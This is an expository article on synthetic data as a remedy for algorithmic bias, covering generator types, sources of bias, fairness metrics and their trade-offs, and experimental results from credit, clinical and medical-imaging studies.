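# Synthetic data as a remedy for algorithmic bias: what it can correct and what structural inequity it cannot reach

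## Synthetic data and the sources of unfair predictions

Synthetic data are records produced by an algorithm rather than collected from people or events. AI developers use them to replace or supplement real records. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) dates simulated data back to at least the 1970s. An early reason for making synthetic data was privacy, because a hospital could publish records of artificial patients who resemble its real ones without releasing anybody's file. Over roughly the past decade, developers have also generated records to make AI systems treat social groups more equally.

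*Synthcity* (Qian, Cebere and van der Schaar, 2023), a paper on an open-source library for generating synthetic data, describes two ways to use such data to reduce unfairness. In the first, a developer whose dataset has too few records of some group generates more of them. This is a form of rebalancing, which means changing the shares of groups or outcomes in the training data by adding, removing or reweighting records. In the second, the developer assumes that the real data carry a bias, such as unequal access to healthcare, generates a new dataset that lacks the bias but otherwise stays close to the original, and trains only on the new dataset. Whether either method works depends on where the unfairness came from.

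### How a model learns from records

Suppose a lender has records of past borrowers. Each record lists features such as income and postcode, whether the borrower repaid (the outcome), and sometimes a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. The lender uses these records to train a downstream model, the model that will make predictions about new applicants. This model is a formula with adjustable numbers that gives each record a score between 0 and 1. The training program compares the scores with the recorded outcomes, adds up a penalty for the misses, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to lower the total until it stops falling. The lender then approves every applicant whose score reaches a threshold, often one half.

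The penalty is a sum over records, so a group with more records has more weight in it. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, analysed how this affects two groups subject to one rule. People in group B who repaid may be scarce in the file because the group has a lower share of good outcomes or because it is smaller. The boundary between approval and refusal is then fitted mainly to everyone else, and the rule can refuse some members of B who would have repaid. With unlimited data, a group's small size alone moves the boundary only if the same features carry different odds of repayment in the two groups. With limited data, the program also has few records from which to estimate the small group's pattern.

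Deleting the protected attribute does not prevent this, because other features act as proxies for it, as a postcode does for race in a segregated city.

### Kinds of generator

A generator is the model or procedure that produces synthetic data, usually after a developer has fitted it to real data. The simplest generators interpolate. SMOTE, the standard version, creates new records between neighbouring ones in a scarce class. For example, a borrower aged 30 who earns 20,000 and one aged 40 who earns 30,000 might yield a synthetic borrower aged 35 who earns 25,000. The method needs no neural network and runs on small tables, but it cannot add a kind of person who is entirely missing from the data, because every new record lies between existing ones.

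A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that a developer trains against each other. The first, G, turns random numbers z into a record. The second, D, takes a record x and estimates the probability that it is real. Training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and G to lower it:

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The generator (G) is ready for use when the discriminator (D) can no longer distinguish real records from generated ones. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, write that GANs produce realistic samples, but that training is unstable and can end in "mode collapse", where the network produces only a few kinds of record.

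Diffusion models generate synthetic records by removing noise. In training, the developer mixes a real record z₀ with increasing amounts of random noise ε. At step t the noisy record is √ᾱₜ·z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ)·ε, where ᾱₜ shrinks towards zero as t increases. A neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy record. To generate a new record, the developer starts from pure noise, and the network removes a little of it at each step. Abdel-Azim and colleagues rank these models highest for realism and variety, but the many steps require a lot of computation. A developer can also condition the models on a label to generate, for example, chest X-rays of older women with a given disease.

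Rule-based rendering involves little or no learning from records. For a face, the developer sets the head shape, skin tone, pose and lighting, and graphics software computes the picture. Every label is known exactly because the developer chose it. Simulated data became especially popular in face recognition, where a varied collection of photographs is hard to assemble. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, describe the appeal of photo-realistic synthetic faces, which spare developers from having to photograph real people. But somebody has to write the rules, and Abdel-Azim and colleagues consider hand-specified simulations typically too simple, and hard to specify when there are many variables.

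Language models generate a record one piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on the pieces before it. Developers steer them with written instructions. The practitioners whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed asked models to reword hand-picked examples, fill in fixed templates, or answer in the persona of someone from a given demographic group. They had less control over the output than they had hoped. One wanted prompts that reflected many social and cultural identities and found that "all the responses were about tacos", because a single example in the pipeline mentioned Mexican food. Many said that the output depicted small populations inaccurately, even though the method is promoted as a way to fill gaps in representation.

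A learned generator can depart from the real data to meet a fairness target. In Abdel-Azim and colleagues' formulation, the developer chooses a fairness measure, Fair, and a level, τ, then looks for the distribution Q closest to the fitted one for which Fair(Q) reaches τ.

### From society to decision

Developers often blame unequal predictions on "biased data". Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, considered the phrase too broad to point to a repair, and illustrated this with two hypothetical engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and its performance on women improves after she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that seldom predicts that women will be suitable for a job. He also adds data on many more women, but the predictions don't change because his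 training outcomes are ratings by human assessors, and the new records have the same kind of rating.

This sort of difference can arise at several points between society and a decision, starting before anyone records any data. Structural inequity is group disadvantage that institutions, laws, markets and norms produce together, with or without anyone's prejudice. The National Academies' *Communities in Action* (2017) gives the example of residential segregation in the United States, which legislation, banks, housing agencies and courts all helped to build, so it is hard to attribute to any one of them.

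An accurate record of an unequal world can still lead to a harmful model, a problem Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. In 2018, women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate. Whether such a gap counts as bias is partly a moral question. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), someone who considers recorded differences between groups legitimate grounds for unequal outcomes will find nothing to correct. Synthetic data can change the recorded numbers, but not the conditions that the next applicants come from.

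The choice of whom to record can cause representation bias, which is error that arises because a group has too few or unrepresentative records in the training data. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images widely used to train classifiers, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it recognised some categories, such as "bridegroom", less well in pictures from Pakistan or India. Even a perfectly representative sample may contain too few records of a group that makes up 5% of the population. Synthetic data address this source of bias most directly, provided that the real records contain enough information about the group for a generator to learn from.

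Rebalancing by group also requires records with group codes. Choosing the categories and assigning people to them is a form of measurement, and errors in it are part of what Suresh and Guttag call measurement bias. Synthetic data do not change this step. A developer can generate more records with a given code, but cannot target a group that has no code or shares one with other groups.

The recorded outcome is also a measurement, and label bias arises when its error differs between groups. Police data record arrests rather than crimes, and a heavily policed neighbourhood yields more arrests for the same amount of crime. Doctors more often miss or misdiagnose conditions in women when self-reported pain is a symptom, so diagnosis records understate how many women have those conditions. Enough data will average out random errors, but not errors that depend on the group. In Suresh and Guttag's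 notation, a sampling function s selects the people, and functions r and t turn their true features and outcomes, respectively, into recorded ones. Adding records changes s, so it will probably have no effect if the problem is in t, as happened with the second engineer. A developer could generate records with altered outcomes, but would need a source other than the biased labels to determine how much to alter them.

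Training adds aggregation bias when developers fit one model to groups for which the same features mean different things. HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose diabetes, differs in complicated ways across ethnic groups and sexes, so a single model may suit none of them even if each has the same number of records. Rebalancing the data can shift the compromise between groups, while a model that allows for group differences can remove the need for one. When developers then test the model, an unrepresentative test set hides failures. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the pictures in two common face benchmarks, so doing badly on them barely lowered a system's overall score. Synthetic test records can fill such a gap, but one expert interviewed by Kapania and colleagues was wary of any use of them in evaluation, because records that depict a minority badly create false confidence.

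At the last step, an institution may use a model for something other than its intended task, which Suresh and Guttag call deployment bias, as when courts use a score for the likelihood of future crime to help set the length of a sentence. Changing the training data cannot correct how an institution uses a model, and the resulting decisions shape the records collected later.

### Measuring unfairness

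Write Y = 1 if an applicant would repay and Ŷ = 1 if the model gives the favourable prediction. The parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people who receive that prediction:

parity gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | group B)|

An error-rate gap is the difference between groups in how often the model is wrong in a given way. There is one for people whom the model wrongly refuses and one for people whom it wrongly approves:

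false-negative gap = |P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A) − P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, B)|

false-positive gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, B)|

Two further measures concern the score before anyone applies a threshold. A score is calibrated within groups if predicted risk matches actual risk in each group. For example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 should turn out positive in every group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) treats this match as central to risk modelling. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

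Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A repay their loans, and 300 of 1,000 in group B. These shares, 0.5 and 0.3, are the base rates. A perfect predictor approves exactly the people who repay, so both error-rate gaps are zero. Its parity gap is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20. The table compares it with three imperfect predictors, each of which equalises something else.

| Predictor | Approved (A / B) | Parity gap | Repayers refused (A / B) | Non-repayers approved (A / B) | Share of approved who repay (A / B) |
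|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 500 / 300 | 0.20 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Equal approvals | 400 / 400 | 0 | 20% / 0% | 0% / 14% | 100% / 75% |
| Equal error rates | 500 / 380 | 0.12 | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 80% / 63% |
| Equal predictive value | 500 / 300 | 0.20 | 20% / 20% | 20% / 9% | 80% / 80% |

When base rates differ, no imperfect but informative predictor can avoid these conflicts. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives the algebra for the first. If error rates are equal across groups, the parity gap equals the difference in base rates times the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, here 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model approves repayers and non-repayers at the same rate, which makes it useless.

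The second conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. Reporters at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be true, because four quantities hang together. With p for the base rate, PPV for the share of positive predictions that prove right, and FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates,

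FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates (p), their false positive rates, false negative rates, or both must differ. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves the corresponding result for scores. Unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, scores cannot be calibrated within each group and also have equal averages across groups among both the positives and the negatives.

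These theorems are less restrictive in practice than their wording suggests. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which allowing a small tolerance left many models that came close to satisfying several conflicting fairness measures at once. But this flexibility is limited. Smola and Smola (2026) show in *The Pokémon Theorem* that the further apart the base rates are, the more fairness a developer gives up for the same predictive signal. Someone still has to choose which measure to use, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false-positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a physician reads.

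Synthetic data can equalise base rates in the training file. To raise group B's repayment rate to 50%, the lender adds 400 synthetic repayers to the 300 real ones. By the formula that Ma and colleagues derive, the estimated odds of repayment rise by a factor of 700/300 wherever all the repayers with certain features belong to B. An applicant with a true 30% chance of repaying now scores 50% and gets the loan. The gap in approvals narrows, and more borrowers default. That may be the right policy, particularly if the recorded 300 understates how many could have repaid on fair terms, but the data alone cannot show whether it is. A balanced file also does not guarantee a fair result outside it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports work by Sariola and colleagues in which hiring data resampled to equal base rates appeared to reach parity. A disparity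 of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from audit studies, which are experiments that typically send employers matched applications from different groups.

### The dispute

Proponents expect models trained on a fair dataset to be fair too. Qian and colleagues wrote that training on suitably constrained synthetic data would give models "these desirable properties", and Shannon, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Bias Mitigation in AI*, call the method an "ethical intervention". Jacobsen (2025), in *Machine learning synthetic data and the politics of difference*, describes the hope that generating more social difference will make algorithms less biased and more representative. Critics deny that repairing a dataset is enough by itself to make decisions fair. *The Synthetic Mirror* (2025) warns that artificial balance can mask real inequality and give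 a false sense of fairness. Helm et al. (2024), in *Generating reality and silencing debate*, object that presenting bias as solved closes off a political argument. Toh and Park (2025), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, challenge the claim that the fix is ethical and free of risk, a dispute that bears on what the political philosopher Iris Marion Young called structural injustice. Few on either side would object to the engineer's fix for her smile detector. They disagree about her colleague's hiring model, and about what, if anything, a lender should do when its predictions are perfect but the gap of 0.20 remains.

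## Adding synthetic records for groups with too little data

The engineer with the smile detector collected more records of a group, but developers who cannot do this sometimes generate them. In the simplest version, they accept the recorded outcomes as correct and change only how many records of each kind they use for training.

### Making the records

Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, designed their interpolation method for files in which an outcome is rare, rather than a social group. In one of their datasets, only 260 of 11,183 mammography samples showed calcifications. The method has five steps:

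1. Pick a record xᵢ from the scarce class.
2. Find its k nearest neighbours within that class, measured by the straight-line distance between their feature values. Chawla and colleagues used k = 5.
3. Pick one of these neighbours, xⱼ, at random.
4. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1, and place a new record on the line between the two: x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ).
5. Label the new record as a member of the scarce class, and repeat until the class is large enough.

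The synthetic borrower aged 35 in the earlier example is what λ = 0.5 produces.

Copying the scarce records is simpler than interpolating between them, but it makes a decision tree miss new cases that differ slightly from the copied ones. The tree sorts records into boxes through a series of yes-or-no questions, and copying leads to small boxes that fit tightly around the copied points. Interpolated records fill the space between the real ones, so the boxes grow. On the mammography data, Chawla and colleagues found that heavy copying produced much larger trees than SMOTE did and caught fewer of the rare cases.

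A developer can add synthetic records for a social group by applying the same steps to one combination of group and outcome at a time, such as borrowers in group B who repaid. Interpolation works better for quantities such as income than for categories. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, warns that interpolation can also create unrealistic combinations of laboratory values.

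A conditional generator takes the group g and the outcome y as extra inputs. For a GAN, the quantity that the two networks compete over becomes

E[log D(x, g, y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z, g, y), g, y))]

Once the generator is trained, the developer sets g and y to the scarce combination, feeds in new random numbers z, and generates as many records as the file needs. SMOTE uses only the scarce records, whereas this generator trains on all the records, so it may learn from group A how heart rate and blood pressure move together and reproduce that pattern in the records for group B. This helps if the pattern holds in B, but otherwise it makes the synthetic records misleading.

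### Balancing groups or balancing outcomes

Suppose a lender's file holds 950 people from group A and 50 from group B, and 10 of those 50 repaid their loans. To balance the groups, the lender generates 900 synthetic records for B in the same proportion, 180 repayers and 720 non-repayers. The repayment rate is still 20 percent within B, and the rate within A is also unchanged. A model that cannot distinguish A from B will average the two groups' patterns, now with more weight on B's.

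Balancing outcomes means generating more records of the rarer outcome, and it changes people's scores, as it did for the applicant whose 30% chance of repaying became a score of 50%. In general, if a developer multiplies the positive records by r, and the new ones resemble the real ones, a person with true risk p receives the score

p′ = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

If a disease affects 5% of patients, multiplying the positive cases by r = 19 gives an even split. A patient with a 5% risk then scores 50%, and one with a 1% risk scores 16%. The ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same, but a doctor who reads the score as a probability will greatly overestimate the risk.

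*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison across ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients, in which SMOTE and random resampling did not systematically improve ranking and consistently worsened calibration. None of the 71 experimental studies in the review's own collection had reported a measure of calibration. *Tipping the Balance* advises against routine rebalancing when the goal is to give doctors well-calibrated risk estimates.

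The harm to calibration varies. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) measured expected calibration error, the average distance between predicted risks and observed frequencies, for two kinds of tree-based model on five datasets. SMOTE raised the error by only 0.009. Random undersampling, which discards records of the common outcome, raised it from 0.008 to 0.395 on the most unbalanced dataset. Recalibration, which refits the finished scores to observed outcomes, reduced the error by up to 66%, although it did not always work in simulations reviewed by Intharah and colleagues. Inverting the formula above is enough to correct predicted risks after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because interpolated records also have a different distribution from real ones.

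A developer who only wants to catch more of the rare cases can lower the threshold. Intharah and colleagues tested this with random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods that combine many decision trees. Tuning the threshold without adding records beat SMOTE by about 0.04 on the geometric mean of the accuracy rates for the two outcomes. SMOTE helps weaker models more. In a benchmark of 104 datasets that they review, it raised the average AUC of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881.

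### Why balancing groups helps the smaller one

Suppose the lender approves everyone whose score, out of 100, reaches a single cutoff c. The best cutoff is 60 for group A and 50 for group B, and the cost of a poor cutoff grows with the square of its distance from the best one. If A supplies 95% of the records, the training program minimises

0.95(c − 60)² + 0.05(c − 50)²

The minimum is the weighted average of the two groups' best cutoffs, 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 50 = 59.5. Balancing makes both weights 0.5, which moves the minimum to 55.

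| Training | Cutoff | Cost in A | Cost in B | Average cost in the real population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 59.5 | 0.25 | 90.25 | 4.75 |
| Balanced file | 55 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Separate cutoffs | 60 and 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Balancing helps B a great deal but hurts A. The average cost rises because most real applicants belong to A, so balancing here has to be justified by what the lender owes to B, not by overall accuracy. Separate cutoffs for the two groups would remove the conflict but would require the lender to use group membership in its decisions, which the law may forbid. A flexible model with good proxies for group membership can come close to separate cutoffs by itself, leaving less for balancing to correct.

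The lender could get the same cutoff of 55 without synthetic data by giving each B record a weight of 19 in the penalty. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*, note that reweighting is equivalent to oversampling by copying. A generator is therefore worth using only if it works better than reweighting or copying.

### Why more records may add no information

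Suppose B's best cutoff is the group's average score, and the lender estimates that average from 50 records whose scores have a standard deviation of 14.1. The standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true average, is 14.1/√50, or about 2 points. With 950 real records, it would be 14.1/√950, or about 0.46 points.

Now the lender fits a generator to the 50 records and draws 900 more. The new records scatter around the average of those 50 people, wherever it happens to lie. If the 50 scored three points too high by chance, the synthetic records will also be about three points too high. The standard error for the combined file is

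√(14.1²/50 + (900/950)² × 14.1²/900) ≈ 2.04

This is slightly worse than before, because the generator adds random noise. Software that treats all 950 records as real would still report 0.46.

Balancing also makes the shared cutoff more sensitive to this uncertainty. In the original file, B had a weight of 0.05, so an error of 2 points in B's average moved the cutoff by 0.1 points. In the balanced file, the same error moves it by 1 point. On average the rule now suits B better, but it depends much more on which 50 people happened to be in the file.

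A generator can improve on this if it draws on information that the 50 records lack. For example, the lender may have unlabelled data, such as the incomes and debts of another 900 members of B to whom it never lent money. A generator can learn from these how income and debt are distributed in B, but not who would have repaid. A generator already trained on other data, such as records of patients from many hospitals, can also help if those patients resemble the local ones.

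Assumptions can add information too. If the lender correctly assumes that B's scores average exactly 10 points below A's and are equally spread out, it can use the 950 records from A to estimate B's average to within about 0.46 points. If the true difference is 4 points, the estimate will be just as precise but about 6 points too low.

### Guarantees and corrections

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Clifton (2023), in *On Improving Fairness of AI Models with Synthetic Minority Oversampling Techniques*, set out to prove that SMOTE-style oversampling reduces unfairness. Where the majority is the favoured group, their method generates favourable records for the other group until the two have similar rates of favourable outcomes. It therefore changes a group's recorded outcomes as well as its size. In *Improving Fairness of AI Systems with Lossless De-biasing* (2021), they applied oversampling to the COMPAS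 data, which raised the recorded share of non-white defendants who did not reoffend from 51% to 61%, matching the share for white defendants. They present the fact that "we do not have to discern the source of bias" as an advantage.

One of their theorems uses a statistic that counts how many of each record's nearest neighbours belong to its own group. Adding favourable synthetic records to the disadvantaged group mixes the groups more thoroughly, so the statistic falls. Another theorem limits the parity gap. With probability at least 1 − δ,

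parity gap ≤ ½d̂ + 2√[(v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m]

Here d̂ measures how well the available models can tell samples of the two groups apart, v measures how complex those models are, and m is the sample size. A similar bound applies to the difference in error between groups, with an extra term for the lowest combined error that any one model could achieve on both. Both bounds shrink as the groups look more alike.

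However, the group that comes to look like A is the oversampled version of B, which can be called B*. Zhou and colleagues define the gap that they want to limit as the one between A and B*, while the people who apply for loans come from B. Writing P(approve | group) for the share of a group that the model approves,

|P(approve | A) − P(approve | B)| ≤ |P(approve | A) − P(approve | B*)| + |P(approve | B*) − P(approve | B)|

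Oversampling can shrink the gap between A and B* while widening the gap between B* and B. The formula with m also assumes that records are independent, but records generated from the same few people are not. The theorems make it plausible, but do not guarantee, that oversampling will narrow the gap among real applicants.

Lyu and colleagues try to correct for the difference between synthetic and real records. They consider a rare outcome, for which the average loss (the training penalty per record) will differ between real and synthetic records by some amount Δ₁. There are too few real records to measure Δ₁ well, so they measure the equivalent error for the common outcome:

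1. Split the common records at random, making one part about as small as the rare class.
2. Fit the same kind of generator to the small part and generate new common records.
3. Subtract the average loss on these synthetic records from the average loss on the remaining real ones. Call the result Δ̂₀.
4. Add Δ̂₀ to the average loss on the synthetic rare records, and train the model on the corrected total.

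With Δ̂₁ for the error that a large sample of real rare records would have revealed, they prove that with probability at least 1 − α,

|Δ̂₁ − Δ̂₀| ≤ ε + C√[log(8/α)/(n₀ − n₁)]

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of common and rare records and C is a constant. The square-root term shrinks as the file grows, but ε does not. It reflects how far the two classes depart from an assumption of the proof, that one transformation turns the common records into the rare ones and also turns their synthetic versions into each other. Someone who adapted the method to social groups would have to assume that the generator errs about B in much the same way as it errs about A. That is hard to check without the missing records from B.

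### Tests on tabular data

Giving more weight to a small group's existing records can by itself make a model fit that group better, so the most useful experiments compare synthetic records with reweighting or copying existing ones. Zhou and colleagues did this on Adult, a dataset of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They averaged the differences between men and women in true-positive and false-positive rates. For logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model, this average fell from about 0.2 with the original data to 0.025 with reweighting and 0.01 with synthetic records, so reweighting alone achieved most of the improvement.

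In their later paper, Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged the Adult training data by relabelling half of the high-earning women as low earners. Oversampling reduced the parity gap from 0.53 to 0.11, while balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for each outcome) fell from 0.737 to 0.724. A method that only switches decisions close to the threshold reached a gap of 0.04 with a balanced accuracy of 0.714. The researchers chose which women to relabel at random, so those who kept their labels were still typical of high-earning women. This made the damage easier to repair than many real recording errors. Oversampling also failed in some cases, such as on a medical dataset where it led one type of model, a support vector machine, to give nearly everyone the unfavourable prediction.

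In *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*, Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025) built a conditional GAN for hospital records and tested it on data from intensive-care patients with sepsis, 461 of them Black and 3,731 White. They added synthetic records of Black patients until the groups were equal in number, then trained a random forest to predict whether a patient's last lactate reading would exceed a clinically important level. They tested the random forest on real patients who were not in its training data.

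| Training data | AUC, Black patients | AUC, White patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.569 | 0.652 | 0.083 |
| Real and synthetic | 0.620 | 0.643 | 0.025 |

The gain for Black patients is much larger than the loss for White patients, and the overall AUC rose from 0.611 to 0.629. This is the most encouraging of the tabular results, and the generator may well have added information, since it learned from all the patients. But the fairness test did not compare the GAN with SMOTE, copied records or reweighting, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from giving Black patients more weight in training. SMOTE would have been a strong baseline, because it matched the distributions of individual variables in the sepsis data about as well as the GAN did. The model also still ranks Black patients poorly, with an AUC of 0.620.

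Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Data augmentation via diffusion model to enhance AI fairness*, did separate the two effects. They added up to 150,000 records from a diffusion model to the Adult training data, with and without reweighting. Their weight for each combination of group and outcome is

w = (records in the group × records with the outcome) / (all records × records in the combination)

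With the 1,000 borrowers in each group from the earlier example, 500 repayers in A and 300 in B, each repayer in B gets a weight of 1.33 and each repayer in A a weight of 0.8. The weighted repayment rate is then 40% in both groups. The parity gaps for logistic regression on the Adult data were as follows:

| Training data | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| With 150,000 synthetic records | 0.22 | 0.40 |
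| Original, reweighted | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| With synthetic records, reweighted | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The synthetic records had nearly the same mix of races and sexes as the originals, so they enlarged the dataset without rebalancing it and did little by themselves to reduce bias. Most of the reduction came from reweighting. On COMPAS, adding 12,000 synthetic records cut a random forest's parity gap by race from 0.15 to 0.03, but its balanced accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.60, and the parity gap for logistic regression widened from 0.25 to 0.31.

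The reweighted results from Hastings Blow and colleagues call for some caution. Their decision trees scored a balanced accuracy of exactly 1.0 in every reweighted run, up from about 0.74 on the Adult data. Perfect predictions for the same people can have only one parity gap by race, yet the gap for these trees varied between 0.09 and 0.11. This points to a fault in the evaluation that may also have affected the other models.

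Ronval, Nijssen and Bothmann (2024), in *Can Generative AI-based Data Balancing Mitigate Unfairness Issues in Machine Learning?*, balanced the numbers of men and women in German credit records and in graduate admissions data from Berkeley. They generated synthetic records of women with SMOTE, with a GAN called CTGAN and with GReaT, a small language model fine-tuned to write table rows as text. As a baseline, they discarded men's records at random until the numbers were equal. For random forests on the credit data, the parity gap was 0.060 with the baseline, 0.043 with CTGAN, 0.056 with GReaT and 0.062 with SMOTE. Most differences between the generators and the baseline were not statistically significant. On the Berkeley data, CTGAN reduced the gap slightly, from 0.177 to 0.159, while SMOTE more than doubled it to 0.398.

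In these comparisons the test records came from the balanced files, so some of them were synthetic. A model can do well on such a test simply because generated records are easy to classify. A model trained only on GReaT's credit records scored 77% on this kind of test and 70% on real applicants. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of studies that apply SMOTE make the related mistake of resampling the whole dataset before splitting it, which lets records made from test cases into the training data. In more than 20 studies that predicted premature birth, near-perfect scores fell sharply when other researchers split the data first.

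## Results in medical imaging and face recognition

In the tabular experiments, much of the benefit came from giving a small group more weight, which a developer can do without a generator. Image generators have a better chance of adding information because hospitals store many unlabelled scans, and a diffusion model can learn from them how tissue looks in different patients and on different equipment.

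### Diagnosing disease from images

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tested this idea on slides of lymph-node tissue, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on labelled images from one source, such as a single hospital, plus any unlabelled images, which may come from elsewhere. The model takes the diagnosis as an input, sometimes along with another property such as the patient's sex.
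2. Generate images in which each value of that property is equally common, while each disease stays as common overall as it was in the original data.
3. Add these images to the real ones and train the diagnostic model on both.

Keeping the overall share of each disease avoids the inflated risk scores that come from balancing outcomes. But if the developer generates images of as many women as men for every disease, a disease that is more common in men becomes equally common in both sexes in the synthetic images.

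The diagnostic model had to detect spreading breast cancer in tissue slides from five hospitals that stain tissue differently, so the groups in this experiment were hospitals rather than kinds of people. At an unseen hospital, a model trained with synthetic slides and random colour changes was 48.5% more accurate, in relative terms, than one trained on unaltered real slides. It was only 3.2% more accurate than one trained on real slides with random colour changes, so most of the gain did not require a generator. Synthetic slides helped most when labels were scarce, matching results for which other methods needed 100 times as many labelled examples.

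Earlier studies cited by Ktena and colleagues found that chest X-ray models diagnose a sex more accurately when it makes up more of the training data, and that they underdiagnose ethnic minorities. Ktena and colleagues trained their image generator and diagnostic model on 201,055 X-rays, 41% of them from women, from the public CheXpert collection. They tested the diagnostic model on five conditions, using other CheXpert images and a separate collection, ChestX-ray14. Adding synthetic images to the training data raised the average AUC on ChestX-ray14 by 5.2% and reduced the AUC gap between the sexes by 44.6%. On CheXpert, it reduced the gap between races by 31.7%. ChestX-ray14 has no race labels, so they could not check whether that improvement would carry over to it.

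These percentages are relative, so a fall of 44.6% would narrow a gap from 0.050 to 0.028. The generator in the X-ray experiment took only the diagnosis as input, so the gaps narrowed without any deliberate rebalancing by sex or race. Ktena and colleagues compare the effect of generated images to regularisation, methods that stop a model from fitting accidental features of its training data. A model that relies less on such features may improve most for the patients it had misclassified because of them.

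The skin experiment is the closest test of adding records for a scarce group. The labelled photographs came from patients in Hawaii and California and covered 27 conditions, including three high-risk skin cancers. Ktena and colleagues removed images until at most 100 remained from the less common sex. They measured high-risk sensitivity, the share of cases of these three cancers that the model detected. Adding images from a generator that took both diagnosis and sex as inputs raised sensitivity 27.3% above the baseline on images from the original source and 63.5% above it on images from Australia. The gap between the sexes on the Australian images shrank by a factor of 7.5.

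Ktena and colleagues also tried oversampling the real images, a comparison missing from several of the tabular studies, and it narrowed the gap only slightly. But the generator had the advantage of also learning from unlabelled images from Australia and Colombia, which oversampling could not use. Because the shortage was artificial, the 100 remaining images were probably more typical of the group than the few a hospital would really have, which might come only from the sickest patients.

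Ktena and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to complement further data collection, never to replace it. A poor generator may repeat one kind of image for a given group, or depict a disease wrongly and train the diagnostic model to make confident mistakes. Images that look realistic to a non-expert may also inspire too much trust. Medical datasets can reflect unequal care, and a generator may reproduce that inequality in ways that nobody can detect by inspecting its images. Some facts relevant to a diagnosis do not appear in a photograph. The same inflamed skin can call for different diagnoses in someone who lives in communal housing and someone wealthy. Ktena and colleagues write that better data and models alone cannot remove such health inequities.

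### Later studies of chest X-rays

Later research has concentrated on generators that let developers specify patients' demographics. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) presents RoentGen-v2, which generates X-rays from a written description of the findings and the patient's age, sex and race. A filter discards images that do not match the description. The paper compares four ways to train a diagnostic model: on real images, on synthetic images, on a mixture, and on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards. The last method lets the model learn general patterns from a balanced set of synthetic images before it adjusts to real ones.

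*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) uses RoentGen-v2 as its baseline. For each demographic attribute, the researchers found the subgroup for which models trained on RoentGen-v2 images performed worst. Models trained on CompDiff images did better both in those subgroups and on average. This is evidence that a better generator can help the patients whom a weaker one served badly. But choosing the subgroups by RoentGen-v2's worst results favours CompDiff a little, because a worst result is usually partly bad luck. Comparing two generators also doesn't show whether training on images from either is better than training on real images.

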